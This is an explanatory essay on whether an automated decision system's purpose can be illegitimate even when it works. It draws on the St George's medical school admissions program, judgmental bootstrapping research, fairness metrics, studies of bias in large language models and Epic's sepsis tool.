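# Whether an AI system's intended purpose can itself be inappropriate: fitness for task and trustworthiness in social use

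## What is the difference between doing a task well and having an acceptable task?

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a flat or a visit from a child-welfare investigator. People judge such systems in two ways. The first is by *fitness for task*, meaning how well a system achieves its stated objective, regardless of whether that objective is a good one. The second is by whether the objective is acceptable and whether the people pursuing it have any right to use a machine to do so. A system can work exactly as intended and still be objectionable because its purpose is wrong. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much each judgement should count and which should come first.

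### A landlord and his model

Suppose a landlord has decided 6,000 rental applications over ten years. He dislikes letting to families with more than two children and has turned away nearly all of them, whatever they earned, though he never wrote this rule down. A software company trains a model on 5,000 of his files and tests it on the other 1,000, where it matches his decision 97% of the time. The company sells him the model as a "suitability score" that will find him reliable tenants.

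The landlord in the story is fictional, but more than 90 percent of real landlords require applicants to go through a screening system, according to *AI + Tenant Screening*, a page by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a US coalition. The software company in the story is the maker. The landlord is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts a system to use, and the applicants are the *decision subjects*, the people the system helps to decide about. Real makers and deployers do not always agree on who decides. Fortune (2024) reported that a management company using the SafeRent screening service refused a flat to a renter named Mary Louis and told her that it could not override the result. SafeRent's lawyers argued in court that SafeRent was not liable because landlords made the final decision.

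Success for the landlord's model could mean any of five things.

| Layer | Meaning | In the landlord's case |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | The quantity that training improves | Agreement with his answers in the old files |
| Target variable | The recorded quantity that the model predicts | "Accepted" or "refused" for a new applicant |
| Construct | The thing that the target variable stands for | Suitability as a tenant |
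| Intended purpose | The use that makers or deployers state for the system | Letting flats to households that pay and stay |
| Effect on decision subjects | What happens to the people concerned | Whether large families find a home, and at what rent |

The training software only adjusts the model $f$ to make the sum $\sum_i L(f(x_i), y_i)$ over old files as small as it can, where $x_i$ is the content of applicant $i$'s file, $y_i$ is the landlord's answer and $L$ is a penalty for a mismatch. A small sum does not guarantee that the model also predicts the answer for a new applicant. The 1,000 held-back files test this, but only for this landlord and his usual applicants. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. In 2017 Epic, a large healthcare software company, released a tool for predicting sepsis and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.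 (The AUC is the chance that the tool ranks a patient who develops the condition above one who does not; guessing gives 0.5.) Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the tool, but a 2021 study measured its AUC at 0.63.

A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as need, risk or suitability. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, stress that modellers have to make assumptions to link a construct to a target variable, which is a column in a file. The landlord's "accepted" stands for suitability only if he chose suitable tenants, and he judged large families by his dislike of them. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, call a model *valid* when it predicts what people think it predicts. Their example is a court tool that can predict re-arrest accurately and still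 be quite wrong about crime, since arrest rates differ by race even for offences that people of different races commit about equally often.

Developers often know this but can do little about it. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare, who made do with whatever data they had. They wanted a target variable to be valid, but also simple, predictable, portable and light on resources. When a candidate target proved hard to predict, some of them swapped it for another. A high accuracy figure may therefore partly reflect the choice of a target that was easy to predict.

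Past decisions can also distort the record. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, consider a child-welfare worker deciding whether to investigate a report of neglect. The worker needs to know $E[Y(0)|X]$, the expected outcome without intervention given the facts $X$ on file. The records yield $E[Y|X]$, the expected outcome under whatever the agency did at the time. Families whom an investigation helped look safe in the records, so a model that predicts the records perfectly will rate similar families low-risk and steer help away from them. Training only on cases where the agency did not intervene fixes this, provided that the file contains everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and that every kind of family had some chance of receiving no intervention. The landlord's company would have a similar problem if it switched to predicting rent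 arrears, because it has arrears records only for the households he let in, and almost none of those are large families.

Zhang and Coston also tested how 11 large language models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which analysts now use to write such code, handle the problem. The models did the right task almost perfectly when the prompt spelled it out, but mostly did the wrong one without that guidance. With no guidance, the six models tested in August 2026 never corrected for past decisions in the child-welfare and healthcare tasks, while five newer ones did so in 23 percent of child-welfare responses and 2 percent of healthcare responses. When the prompt stated the target, the assumption and the procedure, the figure was 99–100 percent.

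A valid measure can still fail its purpose. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan point out that police who predict crime accurately may observe more crime and make more arrests without preventing any crime. When a tool predicts that a defendant will reoffend, a court may set a higher bail, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that this can itself make reoffending more likely. If the landlord asks low scorers for a bigger deposit, paying it may cause some of them to fall behind on the rent.

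A system can also achieve its purpose at the decision subjects' expense. The landlord may have full flats and punctual rent while the large families pay more elsewhere, as Louis had to after she was refused. Failure at one layer also doesn't imply failure at the next. A bug that made the model contradict the landlord on one application in five would make it much less accurate, but might get some of the families housed.

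All this assumes that the landlord wants reliable tenants, in which case his model serves a respectable purpose badly. Suppose instead that he always wanted to keep large families out without having to say so. Then the training objective matches his purpose, and any objection has to be to the purpose itself. The model accurately predicts his refusals, which are the right target because they reflect the preferences he cares about, and the score does the job he bought it for.

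### Good physicians, good poisoners

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant described "imperatives of skill", which state what a person must do to reach an end, whether or not the end is rational or good. A physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are "of equal worth" in that each achieves its aim perfectly (4:415 in the standard Academy numbering). Kant adds that parents cannot foresee what their children will want in life, so they teach them skills for all sorts of ends and commonly neglect the children's judgement about which ends are worth having. He also notes that anyone can escape such imperatives by giving up the aim. So proving that a method is the best way to copy the landlord's decisions does not give anyone a reason to copy them.

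Geach's 1956 article *Good and Evil* drew a similar division through grammar. A red book is a book and is red, so "red" makes sense apart from its noun. A big flea is not a big animal, so "big" depends on its noun, and Geach held that "good" always does too. If one observer sees that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes sees that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. They could not establish in this way that it is a good car, because the noun supplies the standard for "good". Opponents objected that a knife and a stomach are good for quite different traits, so the word could have no steady descriptive meaning. Geach replied that "square of" is unambiguous even though there is no single number by which we can multiply every number to get its square. Once someone names a number, its square is fixed.

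To know what makes a hygrometer or a tenant-screening model good, one has to know what it is for. Calling something good does not always commend it, and Geach remarks that he is not commending a man when he calls him a good burglar. But he also thought that some standards apply beyond any particular trade. A chess move is a human act, and it can be a good chess move without being a good human act. Everyone has to choose how to act, so the standard for human acts applies to chess players and burglars alike.

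Pigden, in *Geach on 'Good'*, objects that people also call things bad with no such noun in mind. Many people think a nuclear missile is evil even if it is a very good missile. If Geach replies that they mean a bad *artefact*, Pigden answers that "artefact" either means too little to set a standard or sets a standard of efficiency, by which the missile is good. Pigden seems right about how people talk. Both philosophers still separate how well a thing performs from its worth, but they disagree about what judgments of worth are about. On Geach's account, they are about what people do, so the landlord is wrong to order the model and the company is wrong to sell it. Pigden's account allows that the model itself could be bad to have around, whoever runs it.

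### Three ways to automate a decision

What counts as working also depends on where a system's decisions come from. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three forms of automation.

Some software applies a rule that people have already written, such as the conditions for a state benefit, and it works if its answers match the rule. In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) measured this kind of success against 95 decision models that power a Dutch government website on environmental permits. Under one of them, the authorities must be notified before a wind turbine is built if it generates electricity, has a rotor wider than two metres, stands outside the North Sea and does not belong to a farm of three or more. Graus had GPT-5.1, a language model since surpassed by newer ones, write such decision models from the text of the law, and on average they gave the official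 answer in 51–53 percent of test scenarios. The score does not measure whether the duty to give notice is sensible. Applying a rule faithfully can also defeat its purpose. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan recount how an assessor, filling in a form that determined eligibility for a state-funded caregiver, entered "no foot problems" for an amputee.

Developers can train a model to reproduce decisions that people have made by informal judgement. The landlord's model does this, and so does software that grades essays the way teachers have graded them. Such a system works if its decisions match those of the people it copies, but it may reach them on quite different grounds. For example, an essay grader can reward sophisticated vocabulary, which good essays tend to contain, without checking logic or facts.

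The remaining form starts from outcomes, with no written rule or human judge to imitate. Wang and colleagues named it *predictive optimization*. Machine learning predicts a person's future, and an organisation uses the prediction to decide, or help decide, how to treat that person. A college might predict each applicant's grade average and admit the top scorers. Such a system works if it predicts the target accurately. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan see an advantage in this approach because officials have to name their target, whereas rules drafted by committees can have aims that nobody can reconstruct afterwards. Housing authorities in the United States, for instance, have put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents and have rarely explained why. The drawback of predictive optimization is that need, desert and everything else that might matter has to fit into one number.

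The line between imitating people and predicting outcomes is not always clear. Facebook's suicide-risk tool, one of the eight systems that Wang and colleagues examine, appears to forecast an event. But it copies a human opinion, because its target is whether an assessor judged someone to be at high risk.

### Which test, and in what order

*Legitimacy* is whether people who use a system to make decisions about others have the right to do so in that way. Sellers and policymakers tend to prefer the word "trustworthy", which is more ambiguous. *Functional trustworthiness* is a disposition to fulfil one's function reliably, whether that function is good or bad. *Moralised trustworthiness* means that people would be right to trust the system, which requires its purpose to be acceptable. Philosophers disagree about which of the two should be called trustworthiness.

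In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) treat fitness as the first thing to assess. Drawing on 283 cases between 2012 and 2021 in which a failure of the technology did harm, they argue that a product that does not work should be kept off the market without weighing its harms against its benefits. They concede that "fitness for a product's intended use" is an incomplete definition of working, because some intended uses, such as predicting criminality from a face, are impossible. Coston and colleagues likewise treat validity as a prerequisite for fairness and other values, since it is hard to tell whether a model treats people fairly without knowing what it predicts.

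Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that debating fair shares inside a fundamentally unjust institution is at best a waste of time and at worst props the institution up. Equal error rates across races do not address the concerns of people who fear that governments will use facial analysis to oppress them. They admit that critics often attack unequal treatment because that argument is easier to make, and that firms have then found it fairly easy to equalise error rates and carry on. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats accuracy as necessary but insufficient for public agencies, since citizens can also demand reasons, participation and review.

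The same critics can shift between the two charges. In the abstract of an early version of their paper, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) called predictive optimization presumptively illegitimate. In the journal version (2024), they wrote that it fails on its own terms, which is a complaint about fitness.

Neither test is enough by itself, whichever comes first. A test of fitness depends on a stated purpose, which the maker or deployer usually writes. The landlord's model fails if its purpose is to find reliable tenants, but passes, at 97 percent, if its purpose is to decide as the landlord always has. A test of purpose alone would have let Epic's sepsis tool through, since hardly anyone objects to catching sepsis early. These cases are a reason to use both tests, but they don't settle what should happen when people disagree about the purpose. The dispute is over whether those who build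 and use a system to decide about people must show that it works, that its work is worth doing, or both, and which they must show first.

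## What happens when a system faithfully copies biased human decisions?

The fictional landlord's model has a real predecessor. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to screen application forms, a job he shared with other assessors. The assessors rejected three-quarters of applicants on the form alone, and about 70 percent of the rest went on to receive an offer, so this first screening largely determined who got in. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen studied how he and his colleagues screened the forms and designed the program to mimic them. He mainly wanted to save time, but he also hoped to remove inconsistencies in the assessors' work so that every applicant would get the same treatment.

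### Nineteen points or thirty-seven

Franglen kept adjusting the program until it marked applications much as the panel did. In 1979 the panel and the program both screened that year's applicants. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, puts the correlation between their gradings at 90–95 percent. IEEE Spectrum reports the same figure as the share of cases in which the two agreed. These measures differ, because two sets of scores can rise and fall together closely even when a cut-off would pick somewhat different people from each. Either way, the school had measured only how closely the program resembled the panel. The administrators thought that was enough, and by 1982 the program was doing all of the initial selection.

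The application form had no question about race. The program inferred race from an applicant's surname and place of birth, and classed people as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated breaches of Britain's race relations law, later found that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name and that women lost three on average.

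In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Joe Collier (2020), then a senior lecturer at the school, recalls passing an open office in November 1986 where an administrator, William Evans, was processing forms. Collier asked him to enter the applicant on the screen as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. When the same applicant was entered as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37. Higher scores were worse, and Evans explained that the school would interview the first candidate and reject the second. The 18-point gap equals the sum of the two penalties in the commission's findings. Franglen came in, and when Collier told him that the program was illegal, he replied, "It used to be worse."

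Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist, reported the school to the commission, which published its findings in 1988. The commission concluded that St George's had discriminated by race and sex, and might have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its roughly 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their sex or racial origin. It could have served a formal notice on the school but decided not to. St George's scrapped the program, tried to contact people who might have suffered, and offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected.

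Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what was already in the system. When colleagues noticed that the program took account of names and birthplaces, Franglen had similarly assured them that he had derived these rules from past admissions and that they would make only a marginal difference. The claim about past admissions was true, but it doesn't excuse the rules. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) explains that direct discrimination in UK law requires no hostile motive. A court asks whether a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, is the reason for someone's worse treatment. A programmer who only meant to copy his colleagues could still have built that reason into the software.

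### The school with the good record

St George's appeared more diverse than most of its rivals. About 12 percent of its students had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School. That share is surprisingly high if the program was keeping such applicants out.

Part of the answer is the method Burke and Collier used to produce these percentages for their 1986 paper. According to Gulliver (2019), *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine*, they went through the names of students who sat final examinations at 11 London schools in 1982, 1983 and 1984, checked photographs where they could, and counted doubtful cases as European. A British medical degree takes at least five years, so nearly all of these students must have entered before 1980, when the human panel was still choosing. The 12 percent is therefore evidence about the panel, and only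 weak evidence about the program.

The 12 percent figure is also a share of students, which means little without the corresponding share of applicants. Lowry and Macpherson pointed out that nobody could calculate that share because the application forms did not record race. If a quarter of applicants had non-European names, 12 percent would be low.

Students could also enter St George's through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill empty places once exam results are out. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports that 37 percent of non-Caucasian students had entered this way, compared with 11 percent of Caucasian students. Younge attributes the difference to non-Caucasian candidates whom the program had marked down but who got the grades anyway and were admitted late. The figures don't show how many of these students had earlier applied to St George's itself. But they are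 the closest thing in this case to an independent check on the program's screening, and they suggest that it was underrating qualified people.

Lowry and Macpherson found the comparison with Westminster more worrying than reassuring, because it made them wonder what was happening elsewhere. Their reaction seems right, because a school that discriminates less than others still discriminates, and a woman who lost an interview because of her surname gains nothing when the school admits someone else with a similar one.

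### What a copy leaves out

Even if the panel was already biased, the program that copied its decisions affected more people than the assessors whose time it saved. Psychologists had been studying such copies since the 1960s, and their work supports this conclusion.

A researcher takes many cases that an expert has judged, turns the information on each into numbers, and finds the weights that best predict the expert's judgements. A model using those weights then replaces the expert. Suppose an assessor gives applicant $i$ the score $s_i = w \cdot x_i + b g_i + e_i$. Here $x_i$ holds the applicant's grades and other qualifications, $w$ holds their weights, $g_i$ is 1 for a non-European name and 0 otherwise, $b$ is the penalty for such a name, and $e_i$ is the effect of passing conditions such as boredom or a headache. Over many files the $e_i$ average out, so the fitted model is $w \cdot x_i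 + b g_i$, which still includes the penalty.

A model that copies a person's judgments without their day-to-day lapses can be more accurate than the person. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) analysed the work of 29 clinical psychologists who had each read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. He fitted a model to each psychologist's ratings without using the patients' actual diagnoses, then compared both the model and the psychologist with those diagnoses. In 86 percent of cases, the model was more accurate than the psychologist. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the models. Even when Goldberg built the models on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72 percent were more accurate than the psychologists they were based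 on.

His equations also show why a copy cannot cure a mistaken policy. Write $r_{\text{judge}}$ and $r_{\text{model}}$ for the correlations of the judge's and the model's answers with the truth. Then

$$r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{\text{model}} = G R_e.$$

$R_e$ is how well the best possible weights predict the truth, and $R_s$ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge. $G$ is how closely predictions from the judge's weights match those from the best weights. $C$ covers anything valid in the judge's thinking that a weighted sum misses. For Goldberg's typical psychologist, $G$ was 0.68 and $R_e$ was 0.46, which multiply to give the model's 0.31. Inconsistency lowers $R_s$, which drops out of the model's formula, but putting weight on the wrong things lowers $G$, which is in both the judge's formula and the model's.

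Asking more experts does not solve this either. When Goldberg averaged the judgments of all 29 psychologists, the correlation rose to 0.35, and modelling the average gave no further gain because averaging had already removed most of the random error. But averaging cancels only the errors that people do not share. Goldberg quotes a warning by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about what matters, a simulation of them will reproduce those misconceptions.

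Consistency can even make the effects of bias worse. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, gives the example of academic reviewers, whom experiments have shown to be biased against surprising new findings. He remarks that researchers with such findings should hope that the reviewing system is unreliable, because then they might eventually get published. Applicants to St George's were in a similar position. If the cut-off for an interview had been 30 and an assessor's mood could have moved a score by up to 10 points either way, the woman whose score was 37 would sometimes have received a 28 and got her interview. The program would have given her 37 every time. Franglen got the consistency he had hoped for, but it took away the chance some applicants had of getting an interview because assessors were inconsistent.

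He could have had consistency without copying anyone. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, published in 1979, the year of the double test at St George's, reported on admissions to a graduate psychology programme in Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated 0.19 with the faculty's ratings of the same students some years later, and a model of the committee reached 0.25. A formula that gave equal weight to a test score, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.48. Random weights averaged 0.39, provided they pointed in the right direction. So most of the benefit came from choosing sensible information and adding it up the same way each time, and the committee's preferences contributed little or nothing.

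These numbers are limited evidence. Only 23 of the 111 students had committee ratings that Dawes could use, all of them had already been admitted, and their success was measured by the opinions of professors, who might have shared the committee's prejudices. But Dawes found the same order in four other data sets, where equal weights did better than the model and the model did better than the judges. These results don't settle whether outperforming human judges is enough to justify a system, but they suggest that a system can outperform the judges without copying them.

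A program's verdicts can also correlate highly with a panel's even if the two decide in different ways. In the early 1970s Rorer, in *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, spoke about selecting medical students. He and his colleagues had programmed a computer with 11 ways of judging applicants, including some that members of an admissions committee said they used. They then tried to reproduce the computer's verdicts with a plain weighted sum. Even when the computer had multiplied the scores together, the weighted sum correlated 0.88 with its verdicts. A school that sees a correlation of 0.9 has therefore learned little about how either its panel or its program works.

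### Two hundred applicants

A small example shows how an agreement score can favour the worse system. A school has 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and 50 in each group are qualified. The panel invites only qualified applicants, but it invites all 50 from A and only 30 from B, turning away the other 20.

The school tests two programs against the panel's decisions. The first invites exactly the 100 qualified applicants. It agrees with the panel on all 100 people in A and 80 of the 100 in B, so it scores 90 percent. The second copies the panel perfectly and scores 100 percent. Anyone who chooses by score will pick the program that discriminates, and raising the first program's score would require teaching it to reject qualified people from B.

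The same mistake is possible with the real figures from St George's. Suppose the panel wrongly refused interviews to 60 of 2,000 applicants a year and gave those interviews to 60 others. A program that corrected only these errors would reverse 120 decisions, or 6 percent, and agree with the panel on the other 94 percent. If IEEE Spectrum is right that 90–95 percent was a rate of agreement, a program without the bias could have passed the 1979 test as well as Franglen's.

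Engineers who worry about bias would probably run a fairness test too. A common one is *equalised odds*, which compares error rates between groups. It requires that

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, B) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1,$$

where $\hat{Y}=1$ means that the program invites someone and $Y$ is the label, the answer that the tester treats as correct. In words, the program must invite the same share of each group's deserving applicants, and the same share of each group's undeserving ones. The result depends on who decided which applicants were deserving.

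| | Program that invites the qualified | Perfect copy of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Invited from A and from B | 50 and 50 | 50 and 30 |
| Agreement with the panel | 90% | 100% |
| *Label: the panel's decision* | | |
| Share of "deserving" invited, A and B | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
| Share of "undeserving" invited, A and B | 0% and 29% | 0% and 0% |
| *Label: actual qualification* | | |
| Share of deserving invited, A and B | 100% and 100% | 100% and 60% |
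| Share of undeserving invited, A and B | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |

If the test uses the panel's decisions as labels, the perfect copy passes because it makes no errors in either group. The program that invites the qualified people fails because it invites 20 of the 70 people from B whom the panel refused, and these count as errors in B's favour. If the test uses actual qualification as the label instead, the perfect copy fails and the other program passes.

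*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) calls a fairness metric *bias preserving* if a program that reproduces its labels perfectly will always satisfy it. Equalised odds is one such metric. A program that reproduces its labels perfectly can still fail a *bias transforming* metric. The simplest of these is statistical parity, which ignores the labels and requires equal rates of invitation in both groups. The copy fails it because it invites 50 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other. The paper argues that European non-discrimination law aims to change existing inequalities as well as prevent new ones, so anyone who uses a bias-preserving metric to decide about people may have to justify the choice.

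Their label can sound more damning than it should. If $Y$ records whether a patient had sepsis, a test that a perfect predictor passes is a good test. Statistical parity also has a limitation, because invitations alone can't show whether the panel was biased. If only 30 people in group B had been qualified, inviting 50 from A and 30 from B would have been right, yet the numbers of invitations would be the same as under the biased panel.

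Sargeant and Magnusson describe a version of parity that deals with this by comparing only people who are alike in legitimate respects. The copy fails this test because it invites 100 percent of qualified applicants from A but only 60 percent from B. The test works only if the school has a record of who was qualified that did not come from the panel. Exam grades served roughly that purpose at St George's. Other records have their own problems, as when a hospital uses past healthcare costs to measure need.

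### Copies that nobody ordered

Franglen set out to imitate a particular panel, but large language models can pick up people's habits of judgement from the human writing they are trained on, without anyone intending it. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. They randomly assigned the candidates' apparent race and sex, so differences in skill or experience could not explain a systematic difference in scores between groups.

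The models gave lower scores to Black men than to other candidates with comparable qualifications, and higher scores to women. At a given hiring threshold, this would change an otherwise similar candidate's chance of getting the job by an estimated 1–3 percentage points. A two-point change is small for one person, but it would decide the outcome for 20 of every 1,000 applicants. The disadvantage for Black men resembles what researchers have often found when they send fictitious applications to human employers, but the advantage for women looks quite unlike the pattern at St George's. So the models did not faithfully copy any one set of recruiters, and an employer could not have guessed the direction of each bias without testing for it.

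Direct questions may not reveal such patterns. In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models trained to avoid prejudice. Such models do well on tests that ask openly about stereotypes, so they adapted methods from psychology, asking the models to associate words with groups and to choose between two people for a role. Across 21 stereotypes concerning race, gender, religion and health, they found widespread biases that mirrored those in society. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so the exact sizes of the biases may be out of date. Any model can still be tested by changing only a candidate's apparent race or sex and comparing the scores, as Collier asked Evans to do.

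### When a copy is the right thing to build

Sometimes people want to know what others would say or do, prejudices included. A political scientist predicting how voters will answer a question about immigration needs a model that answers as they would, because kinder answers would make the predictions less accurate.

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, the model matched people's answers 85 percent as accurately as they matched their own answers two weeks later. The figure is relative to people's own consistency and is not the share of answers that were right. People contradict themselves, so the researchers treated a person's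 own consistency as the best score a copy could reasonably reach. Goldberg was also concerned with human inconsistency, but he wanted to remove it from a judgement, while a survey researcher may want to measure it.

Experts can also use a copy to see how they make their judgments. Armstrong traces this use back to 1917, when Hughes asked experts to rate 500 ears of corn for the crop they would produce. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a model of their ratings matched them closely, but its ratings had only a small correlation with the actual yield. The model's weights showed that the experts gave too much importance to the length of the ear. In a 1980s study that Armstrong also reports, 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. They treated suspiciousness as a sign of danger, and it had a correlation of 0.49 with their predictions but −0.03 with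 actual assaults.

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a model to predict whether judges would jail defendants before trial. Using only the pixels of a defendant's mugshot, the model accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. To find out which features the model was using, they generated pairs of faces that differed in predicted detention risk and asked people to describe the difference. Judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well groomed and those with fuller, heavier faces, and neither race nor earlier psychological research explained these two features. The model was useful for finding out what sways judges because it copied their decisions so well, but using it to decide who goes to jail would be indefensible.

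A copy used in this way gives clues that still need checking. Rorer warns that weights are hard to interpret when the pieces of information are correlated. If applicants with foreign names also tended to apply late, a model might put weight on the name when the assessors had cared about the date, or the other way round. Separating the two requires an experiment on the assessors, such as giving them forms that are identical except for the name.

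Franglen's program could have served this purpose in 1979. He had studied how his colleagues chose applicants and written rules that reproduced their choices, including a penalty for foreign names. He offered the rules as a replacement for the assessors, but if he had presented them to the admissions committee as a finding about its behaviour, the school would have had good reason to change how it selected students.

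### Is a copied bias easier to catch?

Defenders of automation can argue that bias is easier to investigate in an algorithm than in a person. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that discrimination by people is extraordinarily hard to prove, since nobody can read another person's mind and people may not know their own reasons. An algorithm leaves data and a procedure that investigators can examine and run again. A 2014 comment in *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, an annotated reading list, adds that even if formulas for predicting risk are no fairer or more accurate than judges, they are more explicit and public, so citizens can control and improve them over time.

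St George's supports this up to a point. Collier needed only one applicant and two changes to the form to see what the program was doing. Showing the same thing about human selectors took far more work. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. The study had to adjust for the fact that applicants from ethnic minorities were on average less well qualified and applied later. After that adjustment, they were still 1.46 times less likely to be accepted (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.74). A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which pointed to direct discrimination. But the result is a statistical pattern across the country, and it could not show why a school had rejected any particular applicant.

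IEEE Spectrum states that St George's was caught only because it had put its biases into a program. The proof probably did depend on the program, but suspicion came first, from the names and photographs that Burke and Collier had collected. The program itself did little to alert anyone in the four years it selected applicants. By Collier's account, a senior committee reviewed it before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. When Evans raised concerns in 1984, his line manager told him to keep them confidential in case Collier heard. Collier wrote four letters to the dean asking how the school chose its students, and got one reply, which did not answer the question. The dean told him in a corridor that he would not understand the program. Because a door was open, Collier found out that the program took account of race. The school later said it had no idea that the program did this.

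Remarks like the dean's have been common since. In Cato Unbound's *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Cathy O'Neil writes that thousands of American teachers have heard much the same about a statistical model that affects their tenure. Defendants likewise have little chance to question the risk scores that courts use. An explicit formula helps people who are allowed to see it, and the people subject to its decisions usually aren't. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that the benefits depend on legal requirements to keep records and open them to scrutiny. More basically, the commission advised the school that everyone who takes part in selection should find out what the program contains.

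Correcting a bias is also harder than finding it. Franglen's program would have been easy to correct by setting two penalties to zero, but a modern model may have no single number that represents a surname. Sargeant and Magnusson point out that removing race or sex from a model's inputs does not remove the risk of bias, and that UK courts can treat an exact stand-in for a protected characteristic as equivalent to the characteristic itself.

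Correcting biased software does not remove the bias of the people whose decisions it copied. After St George's scrapped the program, it still needed people to choose its students, and the program had been accepted because its choices largely matched those of the human assessors. Younge therefore found it unsurprising that the National Union of Students still believed in 1995 that there was discrimination in selection procedures. The commission had asked for a question about racial origin on the national application form so that schools could compare applicants with the students they admitted. Lowry and Macpherson thought it ironic that protecting minorities should require applicants to identify themselves as belonging to one. National monitoring began in 1990, eight years after the program was first used to infer applicants' racial origin from their names.

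## Is the goal wrong, or only the measure that stands in for it?

The right remedy for a bad system depends on what is wrong with it. A hospital whose software overlooks sick patients may need a better model, a different target variable or no model at all. One way to find out which it needs is to imagine improving the system in two steps.

If the objection would disappear once the system predicted its target variable without error, the system is malfunctioning. If the objection would remain until the system also measured the right construct, ranking patients by how much care they need, the measure is wrong and someone should look for a better one. Sometimes nobody could find one, because no record contains the answer or because there is nothing to measure, and then the task is impossible. If the objection would remain after both improvements, it is an objection to the goal.

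| Fault | What would show it | What would cure it |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Many errors on new cases, judged by the system's own target | Better data, design or testing, or withdrawal |
| Wrong measure | Accurate predictions, but people with equal scores differ in what the score stands for | A new target variable, followed by new tests |
| Impossible task | An argument that no available record could reveal the construct, or that the construct does not exist | Giving up the task, or in some cases collecting new data |
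| Unacceptable goal | An objection that would remain if the system achieved its goal | A different goal, or no system |

If the landlord wants reliable tenants, his model uses the wrong measure, but if he wants to keep large families out, the goal itself is unacceptable. A system can also have several faults at once, so fixing one may reveal another.

### Systems that fail at their own task

Epic's sepsis tool clearly malfunctioned, since a tool that predicted sepsis perfectly would be welcome. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives further figures from the 2021 study of the tool. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the tool caught 33 percent of sepsis cases and correctly cleared 83 percent of the other patients, and only 12 percent of its alerts were right. These rates imply that about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis. The tool would catch 22 of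 those, miss 44 and raise about 159 false alarms. Doctors could not easily notice this because they see alerts one patient at a time, and detecting it requires comparing predictions with outcomes over many patients.

Raji and colleagues sort the failures they collected into four groups, including impossible tasks and engineering failures. Engineering failures include bad designs, careless execution and missing safeguards. In Idaho, for example, a team built an algorithm to set limits on assistance for people with disabilities, and had to throw out two-thirds of its records because of data-entry errors and figures that made no sense. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sat English exams for others. The company classed 58 percent of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office began cancelling visas without the expertise to check the results. Experts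 later disagreed on whether the error rate was closer to 1 percent or 30 percent.

Other systems fail only after deployment, because of unfamiliar conditions, deliberate attacks or careless users. In one year, Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their face-recognition searches. The remaining group is communication failures, in which sellers exaggerate or lie. The start-up ScaleFactor told small businesses that its AI could replace their accountants, but dozens of human accountants did most of the work.

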